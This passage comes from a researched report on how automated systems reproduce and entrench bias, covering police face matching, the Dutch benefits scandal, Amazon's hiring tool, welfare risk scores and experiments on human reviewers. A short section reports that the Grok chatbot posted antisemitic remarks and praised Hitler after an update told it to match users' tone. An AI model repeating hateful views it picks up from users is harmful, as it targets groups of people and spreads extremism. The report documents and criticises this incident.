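| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the software's bias. But the software had a large effect in this example, because white men's share of wrong matches was less than half their share of arrests. The shares in real searches may differ, since the test database, unlike the real one, contained equal numbers from each group.

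The real database is also about 100 times as large, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. Real pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs. But trained officers check the matches before anyone acts on them, and the laboratory did not test how many wrong matches the officers reject.

### The threshold that police lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. According to Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

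The fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every wrong match but only 8% of the correct ones. If real searches worked the same way, most of the lost leads would have pointed to the wrong person. But a blurred picture of the right person can also score low, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. Forces could find out by checking how many matches in a sample of the lost ones were correct.

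The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office has said that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups were large. This suggests that the police use a threshold in that range, so the Home Office's description of the bias as confined to "a limited set of circumstances" is not very reassuring.

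By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a wrong match. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

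Cognitec responded that the police were using an old version of its software, and told Biometric Update that later versions are more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new software can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. The police will still have to use those settings, and the old software also had a threshold at which the bias nearly disappeared.

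### Cameras in the street

Police also use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the British Parliament's science research office. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

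London's Metropolitan Police announced much better results from a pilot in Croydon, with one false alert among almost half a million people scanned. Statewatch notes in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the force had not released the full evaluation. One false alert is too few to compare false alert rates between racial groups. The count also leaves out people on the watchlist whom the system missed. A system set to a high threshold could produce few false alerts while missing more people from one group than from another.

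In an earlier test, the National Physical Laboratory found that the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software, made by NEC, produced significantly more false matches for Black people than for Asian or white people at lower thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A force's overall false alert rate is therefore most useful alongside the threshold, the number of alerts and the results for each group.

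In November 2026 the UK government announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Looking for feedback loops

None of these audits followed a system through retraining. Obermeyer and colleagues used past records from one hospital, ProPublica analyzed COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014, and the National Physical Laboratory tested a single version of Cognitec's software.

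An auditor would need the training data for each version of a model to show that a feedback loop is operating, and companies often keep that data secret. The auditor would also need a control group, and there is none if a lender introduces a new model in all its branches at once. Lenders' data also has selective labels, meaning that it records repayment only for applicants who received loans. If a retrained model refuses more applicants from one group, an auditor therefore cannot tell from the lender's records whether the model has become more biased or more accurate.

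*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler, reports a field experiment in Los Angeles. Each day, officers received patrol maps from either a forecasting algorithm or human analysts, chosen at random. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, a predictive policing company.

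The result is evidence against a large immediate effect on who gets arrested, compared with ordinary crime analysis, but it is much weaker evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm's days and the analysts' days took place in the same districts and added to the same crime records, so any distortion that built up over time would have affected both. An experiment designed to detect a loop would assign whole districts to one method for months or years and keep their records separate.

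Facial recognition could create a feedback loop even if nobody retrains the software. When a wrong match leads to an arrest, the police photograph the person and add the picture to the database used for later searches. Groups that are wrongly matched more often would then have more photographs in the database, and so more chances of being wrongly matched again. To check for this, police forces would need to record which arrests began with a facial recognition match and whose photographs they added as a result.

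## Case reports and official inquiries

Investigators and journalists can sometimes trace a biased decision from the data behind it to the person it harmed, because they read internal documents and interview staff and victims. Their reports are good evidence that harm occurred and that institutions failed to prevent it, but a poor guide to how common such failures are, since most cases become public only after someone leaks information, sues or keeps complaining. Press coverage also tends to attribute every case to an algorithm that learned to discriminate, although in some cases people wrote the discriminatory rule.

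### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, spent years treating parents who had made small mistakes as fraudsters. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature or a late payment towards childcare could lead the authority to demand large sums back at once. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some lost their homes or their marriages. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

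In 2013 the authority introduced a model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. Amnesty found that officials saw the score but not the reasons for it, and that parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, so it had a reason to pursue parents whether or not the accusations were correct.

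One indicator was nationality. Amnesty describes it as a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship, while IAPP says "second nationality". A parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports would stand out only under IAPP's version. Amnesty worked from the privacy regulator's investigation, so its version is probably right. The authority also held records of second nationalities. It should have deleted them in 2014 but still had more than 1.4 million in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

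People chose to include applicants' nationality as an input, but the model presumably learned from past applications how much weight to give it. Non-Dutch applicants received higher risk scores. This may be because they had made more mistakes, for instance on forms in their second language, or because officials had checked them more often.

Suppose 10% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applications contain an error, and officials check 20% of the non-Dutch applications and 5% of the Dutch ones. Out of 1,000 applications from each group, they find 20 errors among the non-Dutch and 5 among the Dutch. If the developer counts every unchecked application as correct, non-Dutch applicants appear four times as likely to make an error. If the developer trains only on checked applications, both groups have the same 10% error rate. To find out which of these applies to the real model, an investigator would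 need its training data and a record of how officials chose which applications to check.

### What officials did without the model

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, which covered many kinds of tax and benefit. Staff were told to use nationality and appearance to judge fraud risk, according to the Associated Press report *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (WTOP, 2022). No model learned this rule from data. *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation* (Techzine) reports that the authority described the list as one of the systems that helped it process tax returns and benefit applications faster.

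A press article in the AI Incident Database says that being on the blacklist raised the risk score the model gave a parent for childcare benefits. An official's suspicion about someone's appearance could therefore affect that person's score long afterwards, which is a plausible way for bias to become entrenched. A complete feedback loop would also require high scores to put more people on the blacklist, and the article does not establish that they did.

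Other harm came from the authority's interpretation of the law, not from software. Under that interpretation, parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes a family from whom the authority was already reclaiming money in 2007, six years before the model existed. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not blame it for all the harm.

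### Exposure and fines

The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. Reporting by the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL made the affair a national scandal from 2018, and a parliamentary inquiry followed in 2020. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the authority said it had stopped using dual-nationality data in its risk model in October 2018 and had finished deleting the data by mid-2020.

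The privacy regulator fined the authority twice. The first fine was €2.75 million for the authority's use of nationality. In Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), the regulator's chairman conceded that the fine could not undo the harm. The junior minister did not contest the fine and called it "very painful", according to Curaçao Chronicle's *NL* (2021).

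The second fine, of €3.7 million, was for the blacklist. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a summary from the European Union's board of data protection regulators, lists failures involving legal basis, purpose, accuracy, storage time, security and consultation with the authority's data protection officer. Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that only some of the parents in the childcare scandal were on the list.

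Pinsent Masons pointed out that such a fine goes back into the general budget that funds the tax authority. The two fines together come to less than 0.1% of what the government had spent on remedying the harm by the end of 2025.

### Compensation and its present state

The Dutch government first expected to compensate a few thousand parents. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion, according to its written answers in the lower house's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. These payments account for about a quarter of the total cost, which also includes support for families and the clearing of debts.

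The process has also gone badly. About a third of the recognised victims failed a quick first check and were accepted only after a full assessment. Courts had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed nearly four in five of those deadlines.

According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. They had qualified because the authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without first sending a letter, but its records showed that it had sent letters to many of them. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for compensation, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the records show that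 a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to reassess the cases, saying this would be impractical and cause great anxiety.

Neither figure measures how many people the risk model harmed. Palmen's letter lists five criteria for deciding whether the authority was biased against an individual parent, such as stopping a benefit without reviewing the case or refusing it over the slightest irregularity. None mentions nationality or the model, so the recognised victims can include Dutch citizens whom the model never selected and leave out non-Dutch parents whom it wrongly selected.

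The government wants to pay everyone by the end of 2027 but may miss that date. More than 20,000 parents had applied for extra damages by June 2026. One foundation that handles these claims settles about 300 a month but would need to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take about two years. The Raad van State, the highest administrative court, said in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), published on 2 December, that it could not set a realistic deadline for overdue decisions on actual damages and would keep giving the agency the standard two weeks.

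The courts are also still working out what the authority owes to whom:

- In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one victim, because it should have foreseen that eight years of demands would ruin the family. As Blik op nieuws reports, the court stressed that the case was exceptional and does not cover every victim's children.
- The same month, the highest administrative court ordered the agency to give more information to parents who suspect that it wrongly labelled them as acting with intent or gross negligence (*Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie*).

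EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government will not reassess the files of children whom the authorities removed from affected families for now, despite an earlier promise. According to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026), a bill that reached parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines for municipal support.

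It is less clear whether the government has changed how it uses algorithms. The privacy regulator said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In 2025 journalists reported that the regulator had found more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms illegal. The campaign group Bits of Freedom explains in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the tax authority called this exaggerated, because the regulator had only questioned whether the algorithms complied with the law.

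### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a clearer example of bias learned from data. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), drawing on interviews with five people who knew the project. Amazon began building the tool in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. Its engineers trained 500 models, for different jobs and locations, on CVs that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

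Amazon's recruitment models learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon had not programmed these preferences. It noticed the problem in 2015 and made the models neutral towards particular terms, but its engineers could not rule out that the models would find other proxies for sex. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

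Accounts differ on how much harm the tool did. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not deny that they had looked at the recommendations. Amazon gave up on the tool partly because of bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs.

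The article supports the claim that the tool reproduced a bias in its training data. It contains no selection rates for men and women, so it cannot show that the tool amplified that bias.

### Rite Aid's face-matching cameras

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or causing other trouble. Reuters exposed the system in 2020. In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said the company had filled its database with tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry shots from security cameras or phones. When the software found a match, it alerted staff, who might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police.

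The software produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single picture in the database set off more than 900 alerts in more than 130 stores. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another store, staff called the police on a Black customer after an alert for a white woman with blonde hair.

Rite Aid's facial recognition system was more likely to produce false matches in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas, according to the FTC. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. This choice of stores would have exposed Black and Asian shoppers to more false alerts even if the software had been equally accurate for every racial group.

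Rite Aid paid no fine but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security and had to delete the pictures and any models built from them. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot that ran in a limited number of stores and ended before the investigation began. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025 after a second bankruptcy.

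The FTC's account shows a disparity and many careless decisions, including a failure to test the software's accuracy. It does not show what the software had learned, because the complaint does not examine the vendors' training data. Blurry pictures and the choice of stores could explain some of the disparity even if that data were unbiased.

### Welfare scores in France and Sweden

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored claimants since 2010 for the risk that it is overpaying them. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions of the model and published its analysis in 2023. Having a low income, being unemployed, living in a poor neighbourhood or working while receiving a disability benefit all raised a person's score. In October 2024 the group, Amnesty and 13 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system.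 CNAF has responded to such criticism by saying that the model is used to find errors and that an inspector decides each case.

The model can burden poor claimants even when its data is accurate. People with low or irregular incomes have to report changes more often, and each report is another chance to make an honest mistake. A model that predicts overpayments will therefore give them high scores. The bias becomes worse if inspectors treat a high score as a sign of fraud, because the model does not distinguish fraud from error.

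The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined a model that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to select parents for investigation when they claimed benefits for looking after a sick child. The agency refused to disclose how the model worked, arguing that fraudsters could use the information. The journalists obtained data from the agency's supervisory inspectorate on 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. They reported in 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others.

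The inspectorate had already concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected that analysis as poorly founded and kept using the model.

The Swedish evidence is unusually strong because the agency had picked 1,047 of the 6,129 people at random. Those cases show how often each group made errors, regardless of whom the model would have flagged. Without them, the agency could have replied that it found more errors among women because women made more. Amsterdam has since tried to build a fairer welfare model, with mixed results.

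### A chatbot that copied its users

Instructions can bring out bias in a language model, as a failure in July 2025 showed. Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that was live for 16 hours. The update added instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was replying to and not to fear offending people. Grok then repeated extremist views from those posts.

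xAI said that the underlying language model was not the cause. This is only partly convincing, because an instruction to match someone's tone does not contain antisemitic ideas. Grok must have got them from users' posts, from its training data or from both. X's terms also allow xAI to train on public posts, so any that the company failed to remove could have affected later models. Grok was not deciding who got a job or a benefit, but in the experiments on agents with memory, some that scored people on such matters also absorbed prejudice from users' messages.

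### Classifying the cases

| Case | Source of the bias | Reproduced | Amplified | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | People chose nationality as an input; the model probably learned its weight | Probably | Unknown | Possibly, through the blacklist |
| Dutch blacklist | Instructions to staff | Not a learned bias | Not applicable | Possibly, through the risk model |
| Amazon | Learned from past CVs | Yes | Unknown | No sign of it before Amazon dropped the tool |
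| Rite Aid | Choice of stores and poor pictures; the software's part is unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| French score | Learned from records of overpayments | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Swedish score | Learned, but the agency kept the details secret | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok | Instructions, together with users' posts or training data | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these cases establishes amplification, because no outsider has compared the gap between groups in a system's training data with the gap in its decisions. Entrenchment is also hard to establish, because the investigators mostly saw a system at one moment or read about it years later.

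The source of the bias affects what an organisation should do about it. iTutorGroup, a Chinese company that hired tutors in the United States, settled an American case over recruitment software programmed to reject older applicants. Deleting such a rule ends the problem, but Amazon's engineers had no single rule to delete. The Dutch tax authority needed to remove nationality from its model and also address the suspicions that officials had already recorded on the blacklist, which changing the model would not have erased.

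## Trials of corrections and of human review

Developers who want to stop a model from reinforcing bias can change its training data, constrain its decisions, or pick the fairest of several equally accurate models. Most trials of these methods use stored data, so they show whether a gap between groups shrinks on a test set but not whether it stays small once the model is in use. Amsterdam tried one of the methods on real welfare applicants, and the reduction in bias did not last.

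### Adding the missing examples

If a model's training data has too few examples from some group, a developer can copy or reword the existing ones. Wang and colleagues tested a more ambitious method, BRIDGE, on their science-marking model, whose training data had very few high-scoring answers by English learners. BRIDGE uses a language model to rewrite a fluent student's top-scoring answer in the style of an English learner while keeping its scientific content. A second model discards results that don't read like a real student's work.

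The trial covered five questions from California's science test for eighth-graders and used deliberately small training sets. The researchers added 20 answers of one kind, retrained the model and repeated this ten times. The table shows the average BiasAmp for top marks, which is how many percentage points the model added to the gap between fluent students and English learners.

| Question | No correction | Copied answers | Reworded answers | Extra real answers | BRIDGE |
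|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

On average, BRIDGE cut the amplification from about 1.2 points to 0.7, while copying and rewording had almost no effect. The change in accuracy was small, between a loss of 0.10 points and a gain of 0.21. The reduction in amplification was statistically clear only where the original amplification was fairly large, as on questions 1 and 5. On question 4, even extra real answers did not help.

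Like BiasAmp, BRIDGE treats the human marks as correct, so it cannot remove bias in the marking. It also assumes that content can be separated from style, which is reasonable for a short science answer but doubtful for an essay. An employer that copied the method would have to decide what a woman's CV sounds like, and could teach the model a stereotype.

### Constraining the decisions

A developer can also restrict a model's decisions. The simplest way is to move the cut-off, as British police briefly did with their face-matching software. Another is to train many versions of a model, giving different weights to different groups' examples, and keep one that selects every group at a similar rate.

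Cofone and Khern-am-nuai did this with the COMPAS data. In the version with almost equal rates, accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and 4.51% for everyone else. Accuracy here means how well the model reproduced COMPAS's own ratings, which are the ratings in dispute. A second test, on 1,244 people, compared the predictions with rearrests over two years. The article switches its labels for the two kinds of error, so the table follows the article's explanation of them rather than the labels.

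| | Black people, standard model | Black people, constrained model | Others, standard model | Others, constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk, not rearrested | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Rated low-risk, rearrested | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The constrained model rated 277 fewer people high-risk. Of these, 190 were rearrested and 87 were not. Total errors therefore rose from 321 to 424, and accuracy fell from 74% to 66%. Requiring equal error rates instead of equal selection rates gave similar results.

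Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this overstates the loss of accuracy, because closer policing may explain some of the 190 rearrests. But they concede that no reliable data exists on who commits crimes, so nobody can say how many of the rearrests it explains. The true loss is therefore uncertain, a weaker conclusion than their claim that fairness does not reduce accuracy.

### Searching among equally accurate models

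Some improvements may not reduce accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues on "model multiplicity", the finding that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. Suppose two hiring models each wrongly reject 60 of 1,000 applicants and make no other mistakes. The first wrongly rejects 40 people from group B, and the second 25. An employer that compares only accuracy has no reason to prefer the second. Searching for a less discriminatory alternative means training many such models and comparing the gaps between groups as well as accuracy.

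Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such a search could work, though they did not run one. On question 1, they trained the uncorrected model ten times with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.17%, with a standard deviation of only 0.48 points. BiasAmp averaged 0.97 points, with a standard deviation of 0.81. If the runs followed a bell curve, about one in nine would show no amplification, so a developer who trained ten models would have a good chance of finding one that didn't amplify bias.

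The developer would need to retest the chosen model on fresh data, since the least biased of ten models on one test may have scored well by chance. The search also takes extra computing, and an employer that buys a finished tool usually cannot run the search itself.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers read each benefits application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted software to do the first screening, flag fewer people and catch more errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

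The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, criticized the experiment and persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that checking everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

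The city had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
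| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row makes the model look biased against Dutch people, and the other rows make it look biased against non-Dutch people. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But this measure can hide unequal risks for people with nothing to investigate, because 53% of Dutch applications in these data needed no investigation, compared with 40% of non-Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applications in each group, the measure would show no bias, but an applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch and 37% if not.

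The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the city gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the others. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for, grew.

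### The pilot and the arguments about it

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at identifying those who should be investigated.

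Accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so there was nothing to compare it with. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an employee was supposed to check every application the model flagged before an investigation began. If caseworkers did only this, the city could measure the model's wrongful flags but had no record of whom caseworkers would have chosen to investigate without it.

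The model flagged too many people for investigation because its training data overrepresented cases that merited it. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher cut-off could have fixed this.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city had tuned its correction to earlier applicants, who may have differed from those of 2023. Chance may also have played a part, depending on how often the model was wrong. If it screened 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

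The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, having spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The people involved drew very different lessons:

- Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.
- Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said it would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.
- Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thought the whole idea mistaken. He had warned that balancing one trait could leave combinations of traits unfair, for instance for migrant women. He suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them.
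- Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased.

Berkers makes a valid point about bias among caseworkers, which the other positions do not address. Amsterdam promised a report on this bias but has postponed it several times. Still, bias in the human process does not justify replacing it with a model that is also biased and finds no more errors. The pilot is good evidence that a correction can pass its tests and then fail within months, but a single pilot cannot show how often that happens.

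### What reviewers learn from the machine

Laws and company policies often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes, which requires the person's judgement to stay independent of the model. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people's judgement stays independent in experiments with 1,401 participants.

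In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image model trained on their answers classified 65% of the sets as sad. The human answers were inconsistent, which made the model's predictions uncertain. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, it did not amplify the bias.

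A new group of 50 people then judged sets of faces, saw the model's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the model disagreed. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's, also shifted, from calling 49.9% of the sets sad before they had worked with the model to 61.4% in the last of six rounds. Asking reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the score is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not fully protect them from the model's influence.

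When people disagreed with another person's answer, they switched only 11% of the time, and their first answers did not drift. The difference came partly from the model's stronger bias and partly from its reputation. When the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, participants still picked up the bias, but less of it.

Advice from an accurate system had the opposite effect. In a task about moving dots, this advice reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants believed the accurate system had influenced them more than a biased one had, although the measured influence was about equal.

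In another experiment, which was closer to hiring, 100 participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time at first, and 38% of the time after viewing Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. There was no such rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

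Glickman and Sharot did not measure how long these effects last. They call the result a feedback loop, but they did not test the step that would complete it, which is training a new model on the answers of people the first model had influenced.

### Following a biased shortlist

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested reviewers on hiring decisions. The 528 participants completed 1,526 trials, and in each they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. The 16 jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and the candidates were white men and men from one other racial group. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. In the moderate condition, the bias either matched what they had measured in real language models or ran in the opposite direction. In the severe condition, the AI recommended candidates from only one group for a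 given job.

People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations were biased, people favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time, whether or not the bias fitted common stereotypes. HR Dive reports that people's choices were as biased as the recommendations when the bias was moderate, and only slightly less biased when it was severe.

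Taking an implicit association test beforehand increased participants' selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Participants' opinion of the AI also affected their choices, but those who thought its recommendations poor or unimportant still followed its bias in some conditions. Earlier experience of hiring or of using AI did not help.

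The researchers had made the candidates about equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers fail to correct a pattern of bias, but much weaker evidence that they would pass over a clearly better candidate. Each participant also saw only two biased shortlists, which gave them very little chance to notice a pattern. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found mixed results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

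Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. Aylin Caliskan, who co-wrote it, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that developers must also reduce their systems' biases. Her point fits the evidence, since reviewers in both sets of experiments judged better, or at least more evenly, when the advice was sound.

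### What a deployer needs to record

A single reviewer sees too few cases to notice a feedback loop, but an organisation's records can reveal one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency, is a useful model. It uses five years of real decisions to compare groups at each stage of recruitment and over time. A deployer could make the same comparisons continuously, as in this invented example of an employer that retrains its screening tool every year.

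| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Selection rate, group B | 42% | 37% | 31% |
| Rejected members of group B whom reviewers reinstated | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Success rate among a random sample of group B's rejected applicants | 21% | 26% | 30% |

Group B's impact ratio has fallen from 0.84 to 0.61, well below the four-fifths mark. The fall alone does not establish a loop, because weaker candidates from group B might have started applying.

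Here reviewers are overriding fewer of the tool's rejections of applicants from group B, either because the tool has improved or because the reviewers have absorbed its bias. To find out which, the employer can have reviewers judge some applications without seeing the tool's score. If these unaided decisions also become less favourable to group B while its applicants stay the same, the tool has probably changed the reviewers. If those decisions then become training data, they will pass the bias on to the next version. The log therefore needs to record the tool's recommendation, the reviewer's own first judgement, the final decision, the applicant's group and the version of the tool.

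The random sample is the most informative record. The employer uses a lottery to advance some applicants the tool would have rejected, then tracks how they do. In the example, a growing share of those from group B succeed, so the tool is rejecting more good candidates from that group each year. If the group's applicants had become weaker, that share would probably have stayed level or fallen. The sample also weakens the loop, because it supplies outcomes that would otherwise be missing from the next model's training data because of selective labels.

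To distinguish reliably between success rates of 21% and 30%, the employer would need a random sample of about 360 people from group B in each of the two years it compares. Few employers will hire that many people by lottery, but they could interview that many instead and accept a less reliable measure of success. A welfare agency can collect a random sample more easily because it only has to check some applications at random, as Sweden's did.

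## The ethical objections

An employer can use records like these to check whether its tool predicts job performance well. A tool that predicts well can still wrong people, though philosophers and lawyers disagree about why.

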